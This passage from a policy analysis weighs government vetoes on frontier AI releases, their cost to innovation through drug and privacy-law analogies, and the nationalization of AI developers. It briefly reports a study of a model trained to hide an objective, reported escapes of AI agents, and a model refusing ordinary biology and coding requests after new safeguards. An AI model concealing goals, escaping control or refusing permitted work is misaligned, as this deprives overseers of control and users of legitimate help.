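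The share of mistaken holds also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 of the 20 were dangerous, the single test would hold 8 of them and one safe model, so only 11 percent of holds would be mistaken. A test that seems to hold models too readily today could become quite reasonable if more models are dangerous as they improve.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and experience won't easily supply them, because when officials block a model, nobody finds out whether they were right. One way to estimate the rates is to build a model with a known hidden problem and see whether testers find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams uncovered the objective. The team that failed could only send the model requests, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. Four teams are too few for a reliable error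 rate, but the result suggests that a government that can only query a model will miss more problems.

### When a veto on release comes too late

A developer normally has a new model for some time before anyone else does, and can use it immediately. If the model helps write code and run experiments for its successor, blocking its release will not undo that work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so three months of work now may bring as much progress as six months did then.

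In November the British institute wrote to the prime minister that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If the institute is right about self-improvement, a model's most consequential use may come before its release.

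A veto that covers only release could even make this worse. A developer that expects officials to block a model can keep it in-house and use it to get further ahead, while the public learns little about it.

Theft is another way around a veto, and only security protects against it. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy weights the size of Kimi K3's in a little over three hours. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security directed the NSA and several other agencies to help companies secure their data centers. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models could become targets, so the review adds a little to the risk it is meant to reduce.

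### Open weights cannot be recalled

An order to withdraw an open-weight model only removes it from the original download page. People who already have the weights can keep using the model and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Before an open release, officials should therefore test what the model can do without safeguards and after cheap retraining.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American veto can't stop their release. The US office assessed GLM-5.2 but could only warn people about it, not recall it. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

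A veto on a closed American model may therefore keep its hacking abilities from the wider world for only about half a year. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October. Officials were also trying to fix such flaws faster, which may matter as much as finding them.

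### Oversight inside the company

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries can alert the state to a problem but don't let it stop the model. Toner's quarterly assessments and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also check companies on a schedule. The act would add an emergency power over internal use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead start whenever a developer wanted to use a significantly stronger model to build the next one.

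Britain is working on standards rather than powers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage their risks, and the institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute had already published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate a model.

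Calendar-based checks are easy to plan, but a model can become much stronger between checks. A waiting period tied to a model's use avoids this problem, though someone has to decide what counts as "significantly stronger". The two work well together because regular visits would show whether the company had skipped a triggered check, and triggered checks would catch a sudden jump in capability.

An internal veto could also cover only some uses of a model. For example, officials could let engineers use a new model to fix bugs but forbid them to let it run long experiments unsupervised. To know whether staff obeyed, officials would need access to the company's logs or inspectors in the building. This would be more intrusive than a check at release and would expose more trade secrets.

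### Relying on the companies for knowledge

Governments get much of their expertise from the companies they might have to restrain. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American office, once led OpenAI's alignment work. People with this background know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends at the developers or hope to work there again. Excluding them would leave few people able to do the job, so it would be more sensible to make them disclose their financial interests and wait before returning to industry.

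Pay makes such people hard to keep. IFP budgets a salary of about $195,000 for a technical employee and thinks senior researchers would need more than the normal federal maximum.

Developers also decide which version of a model the testers receive and how much the testers learn about its training. A careless company could submit one version and release another. Officials could detect this by having the developer record a digital fingerprint of the submitted model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the released model's fingerprint. Hiring outside firms to run the tests doesn't always make the government independent of developers. In 2025, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that tests models.

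### Cloud providers as informants and gatekeepers

The warning that led to the Fable 5 order reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud company that hosts many of Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, so it had little financial reason to raise a false alarm. But it also sells its own AI models, and a provider that competes with its customers will sometimes gain when one of them is in trouble. Officials should respond to a provider's warning by testing the model quickly, rather than accept the warning in place of a test.

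Providers can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is often enough to spot a very large training run, and they can cut off a developer's access if it ignores a lawful order. They usually can't tell whether the model in training is dangerous, and customers would object to having their confidential data searched to find out.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about powerful models and large computing clusters. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Without such a requirement, officials depend on what providers and developers choose to report. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centers, where no separate cloud company could alert the government.

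## How much does a veto cost innovation?

A veto can slow innovation by causing delays, paperwork, and uncertainty, and by deterring companies from starting some projects. The size of these effects depends mostly on how predictable the veto is.

A veto can delay people's access to a useful model. Satisfying officials also takes tests, reports and lawyers. For example, the nationality checks that Greenberg Traurig suggested after the June order against Fable 5 take staff time and don't improve any model. Uncertainty makes companies spend money preparing for decisions they can't foresee, as when a bank pays for a second AI supplier in case it loses the first. Investors may also refuse to fund a model because officials might forbid it, and this loss is the hardest to see because the product never exists.

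A short, fixed review mainly creates delay and paperwork. A company that knows it can release its model in 30 days can still announce a launch date and sign up customers. It can also do its own final testing during the review, so the review may delay the release by less than 30 days.

An unpredictable veto creates uncertainty for every developer, including those that officials never block, and can discourage new projects. This is true even though the veto may involve almost no paperwork, since an official can phone the company. Six days after the government acted against Fable 5, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave the ban on foreign users about a 25 percent chance of ending by June 30, according to the newsletter *One fable was capped thousands will bloom*. The ban ended by then, but in the meantime customers had to plan for an outage that might last months.

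### How much progress happens in 30 days?

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/120) over *t* days. That is about 19 percent in 30 days, and about 11 percent in the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

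If officials hold every model for 30 days, users are always a month behind where they would have been, but they don't fall further behind with each new model.

The losses would add up if the hold also stopped the developer from working on its next model. If a developer finishes a new model every four months, and each can do tasks twice as long as the last, then after a year without holds its models can do tasks eight times as long. If all work stops for 30 days after each model, the cycle takes five months, and after a year the tasks are only about 5.3 times as long. This is an extreme case, because engineers could keep working with older models. But the American framework reportedly limits employees' use of a model during the review, so it could slow development somewhat.

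A delay also uses up part of a developer's lead over open-weight models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the best models. Its V4 model performed about as well as American models released in February and March 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. A 30-day hold would use up a third of a three-month lead, a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead.

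These figures are rough, and they don't measure how much better or worse off people are. Progress comes in jumps, so users either go without one model's whole improvement for 30 days or, if no new model is ready, lose nothing. A model that can do tasks that are 19 percent longer may help a biologist a lot but make no difference to someone who wants a recipe. People can also keep using older models during a hold, as Anthropic's customers did with Opus 4.8. A lead mainly benefits the company that has it, and its customers often gain when a rival catches up, because prices fall.

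### What happened when drug approval became stricter

The most famous estimate of how much regulation reduces innovation is about drugs. Before 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked and removed the time limit.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the number without the law, he used data from before the law to fit a statistical model in which companies develop more drugs when the market is growing. The model predicted about 41 a year for the 1960s, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

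This would have been good news if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tested that by looking at how sales of new drugs changed over their first four years. If exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have bought less of a drug once they had seen it fail. But sales of new drugs held up about as well before the law as after it. He estimated the annual effects as of 1970:

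- Patients lost $300 million to $400 million in benefits from drugs that never appeared.
- They lost about $50 million more because fewer new drugs meant weaker price competition.
- They saved at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true figure was less than half of that.

Overall, the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. These figures leave out the law's effect on safety, which Peltzman examined in a separate, more speculative study.

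The FDA rejected Peltzman's conclusion. It argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. The example was a reference to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but the scandal helped get the new law passed. Peltzman answered that the FDA's choice of "important" drugs was subjective.

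The economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a better criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They agreed with him that regulation had reduced innovation, but pointed out that he had attributed the whole unexplained fall to the law. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever Congress did. Both explanations should also apply to Britain, which didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

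Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs American and British companies discovered per dollar of research. Between the early and late 1960s, this number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that the British decline reflected every cause except regulation, and estimated that American regulation had raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. That is more than a third of the total increase. They probably underestimated the effect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to plan for its rules.

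The law seems to have been expensive, though less so than Peltzman claimed. His method would also work badly for AI. He measured a drug's value by what buyers would pay for it, which makes some sense when the buyer suffers if the drug fails. But a company that buys a model because it is good at finding software flaws won't pay less because somebody else might use the model to attack a hospital.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a narrow AI veto either. Proving that a drug works takes years of trials on patients, whereas a veto limited to catastrophic dangers doesn't require a developer to prove that its model is useful, and officials could test for most of those dangers in weeks. But a month matters more in AI than in medicine. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day hold takes up a sixth of that time, which is a larger share than the FDA's average approval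 time took up of a 17-year patent in the late 1960s (27 months, or about an eighth).

How drug reviews grew is more relevant to AI. The average approval took seven months in 1962, before the FDA lost its deadline. The drug company Parke-Davis needed a 27-page report to market a drug in 1938, 430 pages in 1958, and more than 72,000 pages in 1968. Seidman also describes how the FDA approved no new drugs for heart and circulatory disease between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block these drugs distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Congress gave the official little reason to change his mind, because its hearings examined harmful approvals. The FDA's commissioner couldn't find a single hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug.

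### Do deadlines solve the problem?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews and use the money to hire staff, and the agency agreed to deadlines. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

But faster approval may have made some drugs less safe. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research, describes a study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, which found that after 1992 approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that this was associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. The deadlines may not have caused the problems, since reviewers may take longer over drugs that are harder to judge. Still, an official who has doubts on day 29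 of a 30-day AI review might approve the model anyway.

Hiring more staff would help more than extending the deadline, because it would shorten the delay without reducing the amount of checking. Running two tests at the same time instead of one after the other can also shorten it. If officials still have doubts at the deadline, the law could let them extend the review once if they give a written reason.

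### What happened to apps after a privacy law

Software is a closer comparison with AI and a clearer example of projects that never began. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the loss of about a third of the available apps to the law. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The paper estimates that in the long run the law reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

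This estimate doesn't count any gain in privacy, so it doesn't show whether the law did more good than harm. The comparison is also imperfect because app developers around the world had to follow the GDPR if they wanted European users, so there was no similar market without the law.

The main reason for the fall probably applies to small AI companies but not to the largest developers. In an invented example, a hobbyist who expects to earn $500 from an app will give up if complying with the law costs $1,000, but an extra $5 million for testing won't deter a developer that spends $1 billion on training a model. A real chance that officials will forbid the model after the developer has spent the money might. If investors put that chance at 10 percent, their expected loss is $100 million, 20 times the cost of the tests. A frontier developer might therefore fear an unpredictable veto much more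 than the cost of compliance.

Start-ups that adapt other companies' models are more like app developers. A law that covered them could discourage them from building many useful products, and officials would never learn which ones. Exempting small companies avoids most of this loss but sacrifices some safety.

### What the Fable 5 shutdown cost

There is little good evidence on the commercial effects of the June 2026 order. The most detailed figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a personal blog post that uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers access models from many companies. The table shows each group's share of the text that users sent to models. The third row combines DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

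| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 (Fable 5 launched, then withdrawn) | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai, maker of the GLM models | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic's share fell about three points from a peak that was raised by launch excitement. It was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Because OpenRouter was growing fast, Anthropic's traffic there was about a fifth higher at the end of June than before the launch.

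Z.ai's release of a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order also helps explain GLM's rise, because the model would have attracted users even without the order. The zeros in the table are misleading because they leave out an older GLM model that had nearly 2 percent of the traffic.

The order didn't obviously push users towards Chinese models as a group. The five Chinese developers, including GLM's, had about 67 percent of the traffic before Fable 5's launch and 66 percent at the end of June. GLM's gains seem to have come largely from other Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek. Gordon notes that the four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order. Price probably explains much of their popularity, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) and Fable 5 cost $50.

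OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many large companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. The research firm Forrester thought that Anthropic's direct losses were limited, because customers had had access to Fable 5 for only about three days and hadn't built much on it. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have done far more damage.

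Investors reacted more strongly than customers. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the order, although the new model must have caused some of the rise. Others thought Anthropic might benefit. A columnist in Business Standard called the affair "excellent marketing material", since it showed the world that the US government considered Anthropic's models extraordinarily powerful.

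Fable 5 also came back with new safeguards from Anthropic that sent some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users complained that the model now also refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Until it did, the order could still hinder programmers with legitimate requests weeks after it had ended.

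Some of the uncertainty that summer came from Anthropic, which hadn't settled how much access to Fable 5 its subscribers would keep. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote on July 12 that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty" about that access. This makes the damage the government did hard to separate from that of an ordinary pricing dispute.

The effect on foreign buyers may take longer to appear. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to look at models from outside the United States until Washington explained how it judged frontier models. The founder of the South Korean developer Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. These predictions came from the first days of the shutdown, and Upstage stood to gain if people believed them. But they concern the secrecy of the American criteria more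 than the 18 days, so a fixed review under published rules would give foreign buyers less reason to leave.

### Freedom to experiment or clear rules

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. The argument is that nobody can predict which products will be valuable, so societies find out by letting many companies try, fail and try again. An official who must approve each attempt has to guess in advance, and will tend to approve what looks familiar.

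The R Street Institute points to the internet, where American companies could launch services without permission and came to lead the world. It adds that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. It fears that under a licensing system, companies would compete for officials' favour instead of for customers.

This argument is strong when failures are small and companies can correct them. Users can simply delete a bad photo app, for example. The argument is much weaker when a single failure could kill many people or when nobody can recall the product, because trial and error only works if people survive the errors. The R Street Institute argued mainly against state ownership and accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative. A veto limited to a few catastrophic dangers would let companies release most AI products without permission.

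Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules can help innovation. Customers may buy more if they trust that somebody has checked a product, and investors may spend more if they know what a company must do to sell it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* makes the investor argument, though it doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all. If they do, it says the process should be "fair, stable, transparent, and reasonably permissive".

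The evidence from medicines is mixed. Peltzman considered whether official approval would make buyers more confident and so encourage companies to develop more drugs. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, so any such effect was far too small to make up for the costs. The evidence from the 1992 law is more encouraging. In the 1980s, only 2 to 3 percent of new drugs reached the American market first, but by 1998, 60 percent did. Companies seem to have liked faster reviews with deadlines. They may also have liked the better odds of approval, as the share of applications that the FDA approved rose from 60 to 80 percent over the 1990s.

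Clear rules therefore look much better for innovation than vague ones, but this doesn't show that they are better than no rules. American developers in 2026 already faced an unwritten veto, so the relevant comparison for them is between clear and vague rules.

### When is a hold worth its cost?

A hold is worth it when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit lost per day times its length in days. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the hold, *D* is the damage, *s* is the share of that risk which the hold removes, *b* is the daily benefit and *t* is the number of days, the rule is:

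*p* × *s* × *D* > *b* × *t*

Suppose a new model would bring its users and its developer $20 million a day in benefits that older models can't provide. A 30-day hold then costs $600 million. Suppose also that the feared catastrophe would do $60 billion of damage, and that engineers can remove the whole risk during the hold, so *s* is 1. With these invented numbers, the answer depends entirely on the probability:

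| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm prevented | Is a 30-day hold worth it? | Longest hold worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $60 million | No | 3 days |
| 0.5% | $300 million | No | 15 days |
| 1% | $600 million | Breaks even | 30 days |
| 5% | $3 billion | Yes | 150 days |

Experts who examine the same model could easily disagree about whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 5 percent. They could then apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions, so the quality of the tests matters more than whether the standard review lasts 20 days or 40.

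If nobody repairs the model or protects its likely targets during the hold, the share *s* is close to zero, and the hold only postpones the danger. This was a weakness of the June order, because Anthropic had to make any repair and says it never got the details in writing.

The daily benefit also varies greatly. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of more recent drug policy, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. During a pandemic, more people die with each day of delay. A model that was unusually good at designing vaccines or repairing hospital software could be worth releasing quickly even if it carried some risk.

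The rule is less useful for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe would do $60 trillion of damage, a 30-day hold breaks even at a probability of 0.001 percent, so an official could justify blocking almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. A law can guard against this by requiring evidence of a specific danger, such as a working jailbreak, before an official can cite a tiny chance of a huge loss.

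Officials should also repeat the calculation as they learn more. Suppose they start the example with a risk of 5 percent and order a 30-day hold. After a week, testers find that the jailbreak reveals only flaws that attackers already know about, and the estimate drops to 0.1 percent. The $140 million cost of the first week can't be recovered, but the remaining 23 days would cost another $460 million to prevent $60 million of expected harm, so officials should release the model that day.

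## What would nationalizing AI companies involve?

A government that wants more control than a veto provides could take over the developers. In the United States, hard nationalization, meaning state ownership or operation of the companies, would almost certainly need an act of Congress. It would also cost roughly $3 trillion or more for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, at early December 2026 share prices.

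### Forecasts of a takeover

The best-known forecast is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the US government to have some kind of project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. A few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site and work with an enormous computing cluster. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but he didn't expect the government to confiscate the companies. He thought they might enter a joint venture more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

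Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied that government control would grow gradually, through separate measures. Officials can vet a developer's customers, impose security rules, limit training, put their own people in management or buy shares. Cheng and Katzke expected them to use as many of these measures as each crisis seemed to require, and to take over a whole company only as a last resort. They doubted a full takeover would happen, partly because it would be expensive and meet legal and political resistance. But these obstacles matter less the more frightened the government is, and after a catastrophe Congress could remove most of them in weeks.

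The Cairo Review also predicts gradual escalation, in three stages:

| Stage | What it includes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters | Federal testing still voluntary; companies due to hire auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord |
| Conditional permission | Limits on deployment, on who gets access and on releasing weights | One export-control order and informal pressure over customers, but no statute |
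| Operational integration | Classified development, secure facilities, priority access to chips and power, government direction of computing capacity | Pentagon contracts and Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA; no known government direction of capacity |

The stages haven't happened in order. In June, officials wanted to approve GPT-5.6's customers one at a time, although they had no legal right to test the model.

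The article names four triggers that could push Washington into the last stage or beyond it. The first is a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe. Mythos fits this description fairly well. The second is a loss of visibility, when officials learn about a training run or deployment too late, as arguably happened with the escapes of OpenAI's agents. The third is military dependence, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon set out to remove Claude rather than take it over. The fourth is a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and nothing that dramatic had happened by early December.

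On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. The government didn't try to take over Anthropic in response. So far, events fit Cheng and Katzke's account better than a sudden takeover, though the dates Aschenbrenner predicted haven't passed yet. The idea has also moved beyond essays, and the Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI.

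### What a president can seize

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to do this. Congress had considered granting a similar power in 1947 and decided against it.

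Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. A president who seized OpenAI today would mostly be acting in the face of silence, and would probably lose. A 1948 law on military conscription still lets the president take over a plant or other facility if its owner refuses certain military orders. But that law is about production for the armed forces, and using it to run a company with hundreds of millions of civilian users would be a stretch. (The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.)

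Even a quick court victory might come too late to protect an AI company's secrets. The government held the steel mills for 55 days and then gave them back. In that time, an agency in control of an AI company could copy all its weights. A judge could order officials to delete the copies, but the officials would still remember what they had learned about how the company trains its models.

If Congress passed a law authorizing a takeover, the owners would have little chance of preventing it. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for "public use" if it pays "just compensation", and courts interpret public use broadly. The dispute would be about the price, which is normally the market value on the day of the taking. That value can include more than buildings and machines. After the Army took over a commercial laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held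 that the owner could also claim for damage to its customer base.

Soft nationalization avoids most of this cost, because a government that only regulates a company usually owes the shareholders nothing, even if the share price falls. This may be the simplest reason to expect governments to control AI companies without owning them. Officials got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 by asking it to, while buying the company would cost more than a trillion dollars.

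The difference also gives a government an incentive to restrict a company until its shares fall and then buy it cheaply. Courts try to prevent this by ignoring price changes that the planned taking caused. But if officials had blocked a model for real safety reasons a few months earlier, a judge would struggle to decide how much of the fall to ignore.

### Railroads and atomic energy

A government can also run companies without buying them. In December 1917, with wartime freight jamming the eastern railroads, President Wilson took control of most of the country's lines under a 1916 law. Federal managers ran them as one system. Shareholders kept their shares, and Congress promised each railroad an annual rent equal to its average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned the lines in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion.

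That rent formula would work badly for an AI company. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300 percent in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion, after a loss of $1.8 billion in the same period of 2025. A three-year average could easily be negative, so the owners might get no rent for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. Temporary control would also be riskier for them than it was for railroad owners. A railroad still had its track after two years of bad management, but an AI company that made no progress for two years would have almost nothing anyone wanted to buy.

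Atomic energy was a real state monopoly. A 1946 law created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories. The commission owned the material that fuels bombs and reactors, and contractors such as General Electric ran many of its plants. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The monopoly was cheap to create because the government had built nearly the whole industry and had few private owners to pay, whereas private investors have already financed the AI industry.

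### What would the owners be owed?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the company's value at the closing price at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis. The larger figure includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold. A government buying the whole company would have to pay for most of the value of those shares too.

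These figures imply about 13.4 billion existing shares and 18.5 billion fully diluted shares. The table applies both counts to two other prices. The first is a closing price from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026), and the last is from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
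|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | $81.91 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| December 4 | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The price rose by 54 percent in the ten days to December 4. The choice of valuation date would therefore change the full bill by about $800 billion, and each side's lawyers would argue for the date that benefited their client.

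OpenAI has no public share price. It reportedly raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion it had sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Investors bought only about 1 percent of the company, so the price they paid is a weak guide to the value of the rest. Still, adding the $1.25 trillion to Anthropic's fully diluted value on December 4 gives about $3.6 trillion for both companies.

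Federal spending in the 2026 fiscal year was $7.4 trillion, including $917 billion for defence, according to Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026). Buying the two companies would cost about as much as the government spends in half a year, or nearly four years of defence spending. The government couldn't pay from spare revenue, because it already had a deficit of $1.99 trillion and more than $40 trillion of debt, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports. Borrowing the whole sum would increase the debt by about 9 percent, and the interest at 4 percent would be about $143 billion a year.

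This isn't impossible for the United States, which would own two valuable companies in return, but it would also take on their bills. MarketBeat puts Anthropic's long-term commitments for computing and infrastructure at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. A government agency has no shares to give, so it would have to replace that pay with cash or let people leave. If it replaced all of it, four such quarters would cost taxpayers $54 billion.

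Compensation would go partly to wealthy founders and large technology companies. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, and the firms that bought shares privately at the flotation include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government that nationalized AI companies to reduce the power of technology billionaires would therefore first have to pay them very large sums. A low price would also hurt ordinary savers, since index funds have been buying the shares.

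Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump discussed minority stakes in June. Stakes like these would be far cheaper but wouldn't normally give the government control. Even the full $3.6 trillion wouldn't cover Google and Meta, which develop frontier models inside much larger businesses. To get either company's models, the government would have to split off the AI teams or buy the whole company.

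### What the money wouldn't buy

The government could buy Anthropic's weights and code, but it couldn't force the company's researchers to stay. The Constitution forbids forced labour, and California doesn't let employers stop staff from moving to a competitor. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so higher pay may not keep them. Staff on a state project would also need security clearances, which normally require American citizenship, so the project would lose some foreign researchers who wanted to stay.

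jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years as an engineer at a frontier developer to imagine how a takeover could go wrong. In this invented scenario, the government makes Anthropic remove refusals from a model. Three or four important researchers quit within a month. Other teams have to reorganize around the gaps, and classified work then divides the staff into people who may and may not talk to each other. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

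Researchers could plausibly leave if the government bullies one company while its rivals are free to hire them. This is less likely if Congress takes over every American developer at once, because they would then have to go abroad or start again. Their choice also depends on the reason for the takeover. Many of the best physicists in America and Britain joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Many AI researchers might likewise volunteer after a terrible attack with AI, but they would be much less willing if the president took over their company after losing an argument with its chief executive.

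Much of the computing power wouldn't come with the companies either. Developers rent a large part of it from cloud providers, so the government would acquire contracts instead of machines. Some of the data centers are also abroad. OpenAI, for example, has a large project in the United Arab Emirates, where a local company is building the site. The Emirati government could allow a lease to a private American company but not to the Pentagon.

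Customers could leave as well. A German manufacturer that puts its designs into Claude might not want to send them to a company owned by the US government, even if the government promised not to look at them. Losing customers would also make later models somewhat worse, because developers use records of how people use their current models to train the next ones, as jhallard explains.

### The case for public ownership

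In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government wait until the companies are cheap. They argued that the developers might never make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and open models are close behind. If investors gave up on the companies, the government would take them over and separate their research from their data centers. The research would go to something like the national laboratories, which are federally funded and work on subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy. The data centers would run like public utilities, perhaps under local or regional ownership.

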